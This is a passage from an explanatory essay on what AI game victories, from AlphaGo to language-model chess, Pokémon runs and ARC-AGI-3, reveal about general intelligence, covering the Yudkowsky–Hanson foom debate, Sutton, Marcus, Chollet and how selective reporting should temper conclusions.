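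In *Eric Jang*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel explains what language models lose as a result. His guest, a former Google robotics researcher, had rebuilt AlphaGo with modern tools. In AlphaGo's later versions, search suggests a better move in every position, so the network has a target for each move. A language model trained like R1 may write over 100,000 tokens and then be trained only on whether the answer was right. This is Tesauro's credit assignment problem over a sequence longer than any board game.

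R1's rule most resembles the way AlphaGo's policy network learned from wins and losses. AlphaGo's designers replaced that stage of training with search in AlphaGo Zero, but the method has since spread to language models. The search that replaced it has so far been useful mainly where exact rules are available.

### The tenth anniversary

In March 2026, ten years after the match in Seoul, Hassabis called AlphaGo's victory the start of the modern era of AI. As evidence, he cites the scientific programs listed above and says the latest Gemini models use some of the techniques from AlphaGo and AlphaZero. He expects that combining Gemini's models of the world, AlphaGo's search and planning, and specialised tools will be critical for artificial general intelligence. Lee Sedol, quoted in the article, calls the match a preview of the AI era. Google sells Gemini, so it benefits from a history in which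 AlphaGo led to Gemini. Hassabis doesn't discuss the work on text prediction, much of it done elsewhere, that made models like Gemini possible.

Thore Graepel, one of AlphaGo's main developers, drew nearly the opposite conclusion in an article for MIT Technology Review that autumn. 机器之心's *AlphaGo核心作者：十年了，LLM还没学到那场棋局「神之一手」的精华* (2026), a Chinese account of the article and the debate it set off, details his argument. He starts from move 37 of the second game against Lee, which professional commentators at first took for a mistake. AlphaGo's policy network put the chance of a human expert playing it at about one in 10,000, but the search chose it because it led to better positions. Graepel compares the network to fast, intuitive thinking and the search to slow deliberation. He considers language models to be intuition without deliberation, because he thinks that writing out intermediate steps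 only makes them predict the next token for longer.

He lists three things that they lack:

- an explicit record of what the system believes, doubts and has ruled out, which it updates as evidence comes in
- a separation between knowledge and the process that uses it
- explanations that reliably match how the system reached its answer

AlphaGo's search tree was such a record for Go. Graepel wants a general system to keep a similar record and to have an independent judge that accepts a new belief only if the evidence supports it.

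David Duvenaud, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Toronto, objected that people fail all three tests as well. Graepel answered that people do reason badly unaided, but become good at it with pen and paper and the scientific method. Duvenaud replied that language models with similar tools should then qualify too. His reply is hard to rebut because Graepel's own design uses language models for several tasks, such as proposing lines of inquiry and helping to judge whether the evidence supports a claim.

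Graepel's argument holds up only in part. Search did matter greatly in Go, where even AlphaGo Zero was far weaker without it. But R1-Zero's gains show that a model can improve a lot at mathematics by producing more tokens, without a separate search. Whether this counts as reasoning makes little difference to what the model can solve, but it does matter in medicine or engineering, where someone has to trace an error to its source. Graepel also has a commercial interest in the answer. According to *Metis Reasoning* (Constantin, 2026), Graepel has started a London laboratory of that name, and one of its founders says the arguments that today's models produce "basically can't be trusted".

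In *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later* (2026), Sarah Dean, who teaches reinforcement learning at Cornell, gives a more modest account of AlphaGo. She describes it as a combination of fairly standard pieces, most of them familiar to her students. She also points out how favourable the problem was, with fixed rules and a single reward for winning.

### Language models at the chessboard

Unlike AlphaZero's network, which could not process language, general-purpose language models can discuss chess and at least attempt a game, because their training text includes writing about it. In August 2025 Google's data-science platform Kaggle opened Game Arena, where such models play each other, with an eight-model chess tournament. Each model received the position as text and had to reply with a move without using a chess engine. It forfeited the game if it failed four times to give a legal move.

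OpenAI's o3 won all twelve of its games, including a 4–0 final against xAI's Grok 4. Its first opponent, Kimi K2, lost all four games because it couldn't find legal moves. Former world champion Magnus Carlsen, who commented on the final, rated o3 at about 1,200 Elo and Grok 4 at about 800. A casual club player could have won the event. The best chess engines are rated well over 2,000 points above his estimate for o3.

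In February 2026 Google DeepMind added poker and the party game Werewolf, and reported that Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash led the chess ratings. Those ratings come from games between language models, so they show that newer models beat older ones but not how the models compare with human players.

Chess is also an exception to the rule that newer models play better. In 2023 the computer scientist Mathieu Acher estimated that gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, which OpenAI had trained to continue text instead of chatting, played at an Elo rating of about 1,750. GPT-4 played worse, though it was far better at almost everything else. The GPT-3.5 model seems to have done well because a list of moves looks like the start of a recorded game, which it then continued. Training a model to predict text can evidently make it decent at chess, but later training for conversation can hide or weaken that skill.

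### Pokémon and the aids each model had

*Pokémon Red* and *Blue* are near-identical role-playing games from the 1990s that take a person a few dozen hours to finish. The player crosses a large map, solves puzzles, wins eight badges and beats a final set of opponents. Mistakes rarely end the game, so the games mainly test whether a model can pursue a goal for thousands of steps. They became an informal benchmark in February 2025, when Anthropic used *Red* to demonstrate Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

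| Model | Main aids | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | Screenshots, stored notes, commands for buttons and for moving around the screen | Three badges |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, May 2025 | Data from the game's memory, a map of explored areas, helper programs for routes and boulder puzzles | Finished in 813 hours |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, later run | The same kind of aids, in a revised version | Finished in about 407 hours |
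| o3, 2025 | Data from the game's memory, a map of explored areas, stored notes | Finished in 18,184 steps |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | Similar to o3's | Finished in 6,470 steps |

The table doesn't show that Gemini was better than Claude, because the two models had different aids. Joel Z, the independent engineer who ran the Gemini stream, asked viewers not to treat it as a benchmark for that reason. He also changed the aids during the first run and once told the model about a bug in the game. Comparing o3 with GPT-5 is more informative because their aids were similar. GPT-5 needed only about a third as many steps as o3.

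The models' training text also included a great deal about Pokémon. Google's report on Gemini 2.5 describes how the model mistakenly treated an item called Tea as necessary to get past some guards. Players do need Tea in a later remake, but it doesn't exist in the original game. Training on text gave the model a large advantage over DQN, which had to learn even what a door was, but in this case it also led to a useless search.

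### BALROG and SIMA 2

Davide Paglieri and colleagues made the conditions more uniform in *BALROG* (2024), a benchmark of six games ranging from simple grid puzzles to NetHack, an extremely hard game with a new dungeon each time. The score is the average progress through each game, from 0 to 100%. The best models in the original tests made about 32% progress overall but less than 2% in NetHack. Several did worse when given pictures along with the text. By late 2025 the leading models, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, had reached about 43%. General models had therefore become adequate at many simple games but remained poor at NetHack, which demands long planning under unfamiliar conditions. *AtariBench* found that specialised agents also kept an advantage in Atari games.

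DeepMind took the opposite approach with SIMA 2, announced in November 2025, by further training a small Gemini model on recordings of people playing commercial 3D games. SIMA 2 sees only the screen, acts through a virtual keyboard and mouse, and follows instructions such as finding a campfire. DeepMind reports that it completes about twice as many tasks as the first SIMA, from 2024, and comes much closer to human players. It also completes some tasks in games it was not trained on, including the Viking survival game *ASKA*.

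SIMA 2 can also improve by trial and error. One Gemini model sets it tasks in a new game, another scores its attempts, and SIMA 2 trains on the results. Here reinforcement learning builds on a model that already has general knowledge, whereas researchers in the 2010s started with reinforcement learning and hoped that general knowledge would follow. DeepMind acknowledges that SIMA 2 still has trouble with long tasks, retains only recent events, and is imprecise with the keyboard and mouse.

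### ARC-AGI-3: learning a game without instructions

Most of these tests let a model draw on what people have written about the game. ARC-AGI-3 removes that help by using small interactive games, played on a coloured grid, that the ARC Prize Foundation designed for the test. The player gets no instructions and has to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning. People can solve all the games, and the scoring takes into account how many actions an agent needs compared with them. It therefore measures the efficiency that François Chollet, who co-founded the foundation, considers central to intelligence.

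Models scored very poorly when the benchmark appeared in March 2026. The foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3*, as revised that April, lists a best score of 0.50%, from Claude Opus 4.6. In July the foundation reported 30.16% for Claude Opus 5. On 3 September it published two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, 62.7% and 99.9%.

The same model, Astra, got both September scores on the same day, but with different harnesses. A harness is the software that passes the game to the model, carries out its actions and controls how much it can still see of its earlier moves. Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, which works the same way for every company's models. It scored 99.9% with a harness that uses features OpenAI designed for managing the model's context, the text available to it when it chooses an action. OpenAI announced that Astra "saturates" the benchmark. The Next Web objected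 in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. The foundation, which uses the standard figure to compare models, said it was not claiming that Astra is an artificial general intelligence.

The standard figure is the right one for measuring the rise since March, and going from 0.5% to 62.7% in six months is still very fast. The higher figure helps show what limited the model. If better handling of earlier moves is enough to raise its score from 62.7% to nearly 100%, then much of its difficulty was probably in keeping track of a long game, not in working out the rules. A user who can choose the harness can get the higher performance. As with Pokémon, both scores measure the model together with its aids.

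These scores may already be out of date. In *AI #197*, the newsletter writer thezvi names GPT 6.2 Astra as the latest frontier model and judges it more intelligent than its predecessor but less useful in many ways.

By September 2026 a general model could learn simple new games as it played them, with no change to its weights. This weakens one conclusion a reader might draw from the altered Atari games and Procgen, that learning systems need millions of frames of practice to handle a new game. DQN and its successors never showed this ability to learn during play, and the models that have it learned mostly from text.

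### Do game scores track other abilities?

If skill at games reflected general ability, the models that play best should also do best on other tests, and loosely they do. Ryan Burnell and colleagues analysed 29 language models on 27 tasks in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023) and found that three factors, which they call reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling, explain most of the differences between models. None of the tasks was playing a game, but if games follow a similar pattern, it would be unsurprising for game scores to rise with the rest.

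Such correlations are easy to overinterpret, because newer models are usually larger and better trained and so improve on almost every test at once. Scores on two tests can then be strongly correlated across models even if the tests measure unrelated skills, just as children's shoe sizes and vocabularies both increase with age. It is harder to determine whether, among models of similar overall quality, those that play games better are also better at something else.

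In *lmgame-Bench* (2025), Lanxiang Hu and colleagues tested 13 models on six games, including Tetris, Sokoban and Super Mario Bros., and compared the results with scores on other benchmarks. The correlations differed from game to game. Results on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, correlated with mathematics and coding scores, while results on the courtroom game Ace Attorney correlated with language scores. With so few models, the individual correlations are uncertain, but the differences between games are evidence against a single "game ability".

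The same study includes an experiment, which is better evidence than a correlation. Hu and colleagues trained a small language model by reinforcement learning on either Sokoban or Tetris. It improved at other games and at planning tasks such as rearranging blocks, but not at mathematics or programming. Practice at one game can therefore help with related problems, which the separate networks of the 2010s couldn't have shown, though the benefit here was limited.

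A system can be good at games without being generally capable, and the reverse is also true. AlphaZero was excellent at board games and useless for anything else. In 2024 Anian Ruoss and colleagues at DeepMind trained a transformer, the design used for language models, to predict Stockfish's evaluations of chess positions. The model had 270 million weights and could only play chess. It reached a blitz rating of 2,895 against people on the website Lichess without using search.

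A system can also be poor at games and excellent at other tasks. OpenAI reported a rating of 2,706 for o3 on the competitive-programming site Codeforces, which puts it among the top few hundred human contestants. That same year, Carlsen compared o3's chess to that of a player rated 1,200. Deep Think won its mathematical gold in July 2025, and eight months later no general model that the ARC Prize Foundation tested scored above 0.50% on games that ordinary people solve without instructions. Anyone judging AI by those games alone in March 2026 would have badly underestimated it, just as judging it by Go alone ten years earlier would have led to an overestimate.

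## What a game victory implies: the arguments

AlphaGo Zero learned Go without human games and then easily beat the version that had defeated Lee Sedol. Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson drew opposite conclusions from this result.

Yudkowsky and Hanson had been arguing since 2008 about "foom", Yudkowsky's name for a scenario in which one AI system improves itself and, within weeks or hours, becomes far more capable than anything around it. Hanson also expected AI to speed up growth enormously, but he thought the gains would spread across an economy of many systems and companies. No game program redesigned itself, so AlphaGo Zero could not test foom directly. But it was relevant to two claims behind foom: that a simple design can replace a large stock of accumulated knowledge, and that one laboratory can get far ahead of the rest.

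### Yudkowsky: a simple design replaced centuries of knowledge

During the match with Lee, Yudkowsky (2016) pointed out in *Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo's Wins* that DeepMind had not needed experts on each Atari game or a different company's program for each one. A single learning program had recreated the expertise from scratch. AlphaGo used similar technology and, apart from Monte Carlo tree search, borrowed little from existing Go programs. Hanson had expected AI companies to trade ready-made components as the technology improved, but Yudkowsky saw no sign of that.

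AlphaGo Zero strengthened his case. In October 2017, Yudkowsky wrote in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* that DeepMind had thrown out everything people had learned about Go over centuries, and the program had improved. As Yudkowsky understood Hanson's view, the need for that kind of knowledge should prevent rapid gains in many fields at once. In two years, Go programs had also gone from never beating a professional to being far better than any human, without any self-improvement. He granted that AlphaGo wasn't a general AI, but he thought narrow AI shouldn't look like this if general AI were going to arrive slowly, field by field, with parts from many suppliers.

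His point that AlphaGo Zero used only four of Google's specialised chips applies to playing, not training. Although its design was simple, Epoch estimates that training it took about as much computation as training GPT-3.

His comparison with human history is more convincing. Go has tens of millions of players, who have surely played far more than 4.9 million games between them. AlphaGo Zero needed much more practice than any one person gets, but probably much less than all the human play that modern professionals have learned from.

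Yudkowsky had made a broader claim in January 2016, after the Fan Hui match. People play Go largely by intuition, so a neural network's success at it suggested to him that human intelligence isn't very complicated and that current algorithms had found some of its foundations. A participant in the forum thread *[Link] AlphaGo* objected that when programs first beat champions at checkers and chess, an observer could equally have concluded that searching through combinations was the foundation of intelligence, even though chess players and Go players have the same kind of brain. Researchers had hoped that serious progress in chess would yield techniques for real-world problems, but Schaul, Togelius and Schmidhuber (2011) conclude in *Measuring Intelligence through Games* that it didn't.

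The objection is weaker against AlphaGo than it would have been against Deep Blue, because AlphaGo's type of network had already succeeded at recognising images and playing Atari games. Another participant in the thread took that as a sign that superhuman performance at everything was close, since the brain uses much the same circuitry for vision as for other thinking. The reply was that a laptop runs spreadsheets and video games on the same circuits, but nobody infers that one program could do both.

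### Hanson: one more simple tool

Hanson replied within days that Yudkowsky was measuring the wrong thing. He argued that foom depends on how fast one system's abilities can grow compared with the rest of the world's, over a range of tasks as broad as the world economy. Computer science already had simple, general tools that beat people at particular jobs, such as sorting algorithms for ordering lists and linear regression for making predictions in many fields. Hanson considered AlphaGo Zero a welcome addition to these tools, but said they had never come close to producing broad ability.

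Hanson added that programmers solve most problems by combining many simple tools, and that their main difficulty is managing the resulting complexity. He argued that progress averaged over all fields had been slow, and that at past rates human-level AI might take centuries. One reader objected that AlphaGo Zero had done better than its predecessors with fewer parts, which looked like evidence against the need for complexity. Hanson answered that he was treating AlphaGo Zero as the difference between having N simple general tools and having N + 1.

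Richard Ngo's optimistic summary counts games among AI's great successes, but his optimism is about the methods. He agrees with Hanson about the trained programs, writing in *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty* that the policies that beat people at Go, StarCraft and Dota were nowhere near generalising to anything else.

Two years later, in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson conceded that AlphaGo was a "lump", meaning a larger advance than steady progress by all research teams would have produced. He did not think it was larger than other lumps in seventy years of computer science. He also recalled a blog post, apparently Brundage's, which had found that AlphaGo was on trend after adjusting for its computing power. The post is weak support for his view, because AlphaGo was already strong on a single machine.

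### What would have changed their minds

Hanson told AI Impacts that he would want to see an innovation in architecture, the overall design of a system, that greatly improved performance. A 10% improvement would be worth having but would not change the larger picture, while an architecture that made a system 10 or 100 times better could let one team suddenly pull far ahead. He suggested measuring the effect of architecture by varying the design and the effort separately.

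DeepMind had already published something close to that measurement. The two changes to AlphaGo Zero's network design had each added about 600 Elo points. Hanson didn't say what units his factor of 10 was in, but computing power is a natural choice. Grace estimated that each doubling of computing power gave a Go program about 100 points, so either change was equivalent to six doublings, or 64 times the computing power. Andy Jones measured steeper gains in Hex, 500 points for each tenfold increase, and at that rate either change was still equivalent to about 16 times the computing power. Architecture therefore passed Hanson's test in Go. DeepMind's lead didn't last, because it published the method. Within about a year, volunteers were training Leela Zero and Facebook had released ELF OpenGo.

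Yudkowsky thought Hanson's side now needed to assume that the world contains many facts that are very hard to learn, that people collected them over centuries, and that an AI can't absorb them quickly through a good architecture, even though people learn them from one another. He asked people to watch for signs that this assumption was false, but did not name a result that would count against his own view. In 2016 he had said that the next warning sign might be a sudden jump in machines' ability to write programs.

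Language models have since weakened that assumption considerably. GPT-3 absorbed an enormous amount of human knowledge from text with a fairly simple design, and AI learned to write simple code earlier than the surveyed experts expected. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, commented under Yudkowsky's post that much of it could equally describe GPT-2 and GPT-3, in which a standard design and huge amounts of computation beat more specialised algorithms. By September 2021, in *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*, Yudkowsky thought that events had gone further in his direction than he himself had argued. He was surprised by how simple a system's design can be while still allowing it to generalise.

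But these models succeeded by learning from human knowledge, which AlphaGo Zero did not use. In 2017 Yudkowsky took AlphaGo Zero as confirming his view that people's accumulated skills are poor. That was a fair conclusion about Go, but outside Go those skills turned out to be the best training data available.

*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later review of predictions from the original debate, puts Hanson slightly ahead overall. Yudkowsky was right to dismiss Cyc, a project that stores knowledge as hand-written logical statements, which Hanson had considered promising. Yudkowsky also looks right that AI would arrive before computer copies of human brains. Hanson was right that designs would converge, so that researchers could easily reuse one another's trained networks and improvements. He had also put more weight on computing power, while Yudkowsky had guessed that a desktop computer from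 2008, or perhaps 1996, could run a mind about as clever as a person's. A comment on the review disputes the overall verdict, because Hanson's model seemed to imply that deep learning could not work at all without custom engineering for each skill.

That comment addresses the part of the debate that the game results were about. Hanson's view that AI would need separate tools has held up badly, since one language model can translate, write code and play a passable game of chess. He did better on where the ability comes from. In the original debate he predicted that advanced AI would owe its breadth mainly to vast mental content and computing resources, which describes GPT-3 well.

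### Sutton and "Reward is Enough": the methods are general

Richard Sutton, who developed the learning rule that Tesauro used for TD-Gammon, gave the most influential argument for general methods in his essay "The Bitter Lesson" (2019). He describes a pattern across seventy years of AI in which researchers build their own understanding of a problem into a program. This helps at first and is satisfying, but progress levels off, and eventually a simpler method that can use more computation overtakes theirs.

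In "The Bitter Lesson", Rich Sutton argues that general methods that use more computation eventually beat methods built on human knowledge, and his first two examples are chess and Go. Many chess researchers had tried to capture how masters think, but Deep Blue beat Kasparov with massive search. Go researchers spent years trying to avoid search, but twenty years later, search and learning by self-play succeeded once they ran on a large enough scale. Sutton finds the same pattern in speech recognition and computer vision, so his case doesn't depend on games alone. He concludes that search and learning are the two methods that keep improving as computation grows, and that designers should build in ways of discovering knowledge instead of the knowledge itself.

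Several results from the game and navigation research fit Sutton's claim well. AlphaGo Zero overtook a network trained on human moves, and learned point-goal navigation overtook a mapping program once the agents had far more experience. But hand-written steering rules won Togelius's car-racing contests, AlphaStar reached the top league only when it started from human games, and in real homes the program that used a map and a planner beat the one that learned everything from pixels. Sutton can answer that he was writing about the long run. This makes his claim hard to refute, because any hand-built method that leads today may lose its lead later.

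David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project, went further with Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Sutton in "Reward is Enough" (2021). They proposed that an agent could develop all the abilities associated with intelligence by maximising a single reward in a rich enough environment. For example, a squirrel that needs to collect food has to recognise nuts, remember where it buried them and keep other squirrels away. On this view, perception, memory and social skill don't each need a separate objective.

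"Reward Is Enough" (2021) uses AlphaZero as one of its main examples. Go researchers had treated openings, good shape, tactics and endgames as separate problems, each with its own technique. AlphaZero's only reward was +1 for a win or −1 for a loss at the end of each game, and it learned to handle all of these together.

This is good evidence that one reward can produce many skills within one game. It is weaker evidence about the world outside it, because every game of Go ends in a result the agent can learn from. Montezuma's Revenge also has rewards, but DQN scored zero because it never found any. Silver and his co-authors acknowledge that they offer no guarantee about how much experience an agent would need. If there is no limit on experience, the hypothesis may well be true and still be of little use for predicting AI progress. Evolution, for example, produced intelligence by something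 like trial and error, but it took billions of years.

### Marcus: what DeepMind built in

In "Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence" (2018), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus disputes Silver and colleagues' description of AlphaGo Zero as starting from a blank slate. The program's designers had built in Monte Carlo tree search, the rules of the game, and a network whose filters detect the same pattern anywhere on the board. Marcus compares such machinery to the abilities that infants may be born with, such as a sense that objects persist. He thinks AI needs more built-in structure of this kind, and he sees AlphaZero's success as evidence for that view.

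MuZero later searched without being given the rules, so that part of the structure wasn't essential. Search is harder to dismiss, because AlphaGo Zero was far weaker without it. The filters also mattered, at least in Zhang and colleagues' maze experiments.

Sutton could accept all these facts, since search is one of the two methods he recommends building in. He and Marcus disagree about how much more a broad system needs. In "A Better Lesson" (2019), a reply to Sutton, the roboticist Rodney Brooks made the related point that people designed the filters that made image recognition work, so they were now applying their ingenuity to designing the network instead of the features.

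Later systems provide some evidence for each side. Transformers, the networks behind language models, have less built-in spatial structure than convolutional networks, and they did better as data grew, as Sutton would expect. But DeepSeek could not get tree search, which had been essential in Go, to improve a language model. Some of AlphaZero's structure evidently suited board games in particular, and people have to notice such a fit before they can exploit it.

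### Chollet: skill that practice can buy

In "On the Measure of Intelligence" (2019), François Chollet argues that skill at a task is weak evidence of intelligence if the program's designers can produce that skill themselves. They can write their knowledge of the solution into the program, or train it on nearly every situation that matters. A program that stored the right answer to every possible question would be perfectly skilled without being intelligent.

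He defines a system's intelligence as how efficiently it acquires new skills over a range of tasks, given its prior knowledge, its experience and how far the tasks differ from those it has already met. In his formula, a task counts for more if it demands more generalisation, and for less if the system started with more knowledge or needed more experience. The formula relies on the length of the shortest program that solves a task, which no algorithm can compute in general, so the formula can guide the design of tests but can't be used to calculate a system's intelligence.

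By Chollet's definition, OpenAI Five's victory over OG is evidence of great skill but little intelligence. The agent played only a reduced version of one game. Its prior knowledge included scripted purchases, hand-picked rewards and exact data on every visible unit, and it trained on about 45,000 years of play. The matches required only moderate generalisation, because the map, rules and heroes were the same as in training and only the opponents were new.

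The definition also makes some less publicized results look more important. A table of Atari scores would show no progress from DQN to EfficientZero, but EfficientZero needed much less practice, which was a large advance by Chollet's measure.

Chollet's argument has a practical limit. An employer who wants a job done doesn't care whether the worker learned it efficiently. Where a computer can easily simulate the job, skill gained through extensive practice is as useful as any other kind, and enough of it could change an economy. His objection matters most for tasks that nobody can simulate, or that change faster than a system can practise them.

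### How laboratories choose their victories

Researchers didn't draw Go and Atari at random from all the things people do. Schaul and colleagues list the features that make games convenient for testing AI, and they name the features on which other research problems fall far short of games. Four of these features directly affect how easily an agent can learn by trial and error:

| Research problem | Simple rules | Natural score | Gradual rise in difficulty | Speed |
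|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical robots | Falls short | Falls short | Falls short | Falls short |
| Simulated robots | Falls short | Falls short | Falls short | – |
| Language | Falls short | Falls short | – | – |
| Theorem proving | – | – | Falls short | – |

The reasons for choosing games are therefore also reasons to expect learning agents to do unusually well at them. The table predates DQN and was a fairly good guide to where AlphaZero's approach would later work. AlphaProof succeeded in theorem proving, which has simple rules and a natural score. Laboratories working on language first had to get a score from human raters, because language has no natural one.

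A program can also generate its own training data for a game like Go, because the rules stay the same and it can play itself as many times as computing time allows. One participant in *[Link] AlphaGo* took the Fan Hui match to mean that AI could now outdo people at any task, given enough training data. Another asked what "enough" would mean for something like the American economy. Data from the 1950s may no longer apply, so there is a limit to how much relevant data anyone can collect.

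A second kind of selection comes after the experiment. A laboratory announces a win over a champion at a press conference, but it can drop a failed project without telling anyone. DeepSeek was unusual in publishing a list of its unsuccessful attempts. Laboratories can also narrow a task until their program can do it, as OpenAI did when it limited the heroes in Dota 2. Benchmarks partly protect against this selection. DeepMind had to report DQN's score of zero on Montezuma's Revenge because it was one of the 49 Atari games in the benchmark, but someone had still chosen Atari games as the test.

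### How far should one win move an observer?

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, shows how much these points matter. Suppose an observer is deciding between two views. On the first, a few general methods are enough for broad AI. On the second, broad AI needs many separate tools. The rule is

odds after = odds before × (chance of the evidence on the first view / chance of the evidence on the second)

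These numbers are invented for illustration. The observer first gives the view that a few methods suffice for AI a 30% chance, which is odds of 3 to 7, or 0.43. A program then beats the champion at a board game. If that view is right, such a win had a 90% chance. If AI instead needs many tools, the win was still fairly likely, say 60%, because one of those tools might be good at board games. The win was therefore 0.9/0.6, or 1.5, times as likely under the first view. Multiplying the odds by 1.5 raises them to 0.64, so the observer's belief in the first view rises from 30% to 39%.

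Nine more wins follow, all by the same method in similar games. The observer already learned from the first win that the method suits games with exact rules and a clear score, and so should now expect further wins on either view. If each win has a 98% chance on the first view and 95% on the second, all nine together multiply the odds by only about 1.3, and the belief ends at 46%. Multiplying the odds by 1.5 for each win would raise the belief to 96%, but that would be right only if each win were a fresh test.

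Selective reporting can weaken the evidence even more. Suppose a laboratory tries its method on randomly chosen ordinary tasks, and each attempt has a 50% chance of success if the first view is right and a 10% chance if the second is.

| What the observer learns | Chance on the first view | Chance on the second view | Belief in the first view afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| One win at a board game | 90% | 60% | 39% |
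| Ten wins, wrongly treated as independent | 35% | 0.6% | 96% |
| Ten wins by one method | 75% | 38% | 46% |
| One random task, which succeeds | 50% | 10% | 68% |
| At least one success in ten random tasks | 99.9% | 65% | 40% |
| Exactly one success in ten random tasks | 1% | 39% | 1% |

The last three rows could all describe the same success. If the laboratory made only one attempt, the success is strong evidence that a few methods suffice. If it made ten attempts and announces only that something worked, the evidence is about as weak as that from a single board-game win. If it also publishes the nine failures, the observer should almost entirely abandon the first view.

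The example also helps show where Yudkowsky and Hanson disagree. Someone who reasons like Hanson expects simple tools to keep appearing in either kind of world, so he might put the chance of AlphaGo Zero at 90% in both and stay at 30%. Someone who reasons like Yudkowsky thinks AlphaGo Zero would be unlikely in a world of many tools. If he puts its chance at 10% in that world and 90% in the other, the same win moves him from 30% to 79%. More game victories can't settle this kind of dispute. Results from tasks that the laboratory didn't choose would help more, and language models have produced many of these because their users decide what to ask.

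### A weighted test over many games

Schaul and colleagues had proposed a way to reduce the selection problem before any of the famous victories. They would test an agent on a large sample of games and combine the results into one score. They start from a definition by Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, and Marcus Hutter, for whom intelligence is the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments:

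intelligence of an agent = Σ 2^(−K) × V, summed over all environments

V is the agent's expected total reward in an environment. K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment, so each extra bit halves the environment's weight.

Three imaginary games, with descriptions of 3, 4 and 6 bits, have weights of 1/8, 1/16 and 1/64. A specialist that plays the third game perfectly and scores zero on the others gets a weighted total of 1/64, or about 0.016. An agent that gets half the maximum score on all three totals about 0.102, more than six times as much. AlphaZero's chess network would be this kind of specialist.

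Nobody can use the original definition directly, because no algorithm can find the shortest description of every environment. Schaul and colleagues instead use the length of the game's description in a language for writing games, plus the logarithm of the game's running time. A computer draws games at random from this language, favoring simpler ones, and the agent's score is its average over the sample. The longer the test runs, the more accurate the score.

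The agent also gets a fixed amount of time for each game. It can spend part of that time learning, but must then declare that it is ready, and only its average result after that counts. This partly addresses Chollet's complaint, since an agent that needs 45,000 years of practice would run out of time. But the time limit doesn't stop a laboratory from training its agent beforehand on millions of games from the same generator.

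Schaul and colleagues defend giving simple games the most weight because complex games are far more numerous, so they still count for a lot together, and because a general agent ought to manage simple tasks. They would question the general intelligence of a mathematical genius who can't tie his shoes. Many random games would be trivial or impossible, but every competent agent would get the same result on those, so the ranking would depend on the interesting games.

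The choice of language is a more serious difficulty, as they partly concede. One existing language could describe only games in which players see everything, and another suited mainly variants of Pac-Man. Whoever writes the language decides which skills the test rewards, so this method still involves selection, although in a form that outsiders can inspect. ARC-AGI-3 follows a similar idea, using unfamiliar games and counting actions, but people design its games by hand.

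In 2011 Schaul and colleagues wrote that an agent able to play both Go and poker at a high level would arguably be more generally intelligent than anything that existed then. DeepMind's Student of Games (2023) came close to this. It used one algorithm, which combined search, learning and reasoning about hidden cards, to play strong chess, Go and poker. But it trained a separate network for each game, so no single trained agent could play both Go and poker.
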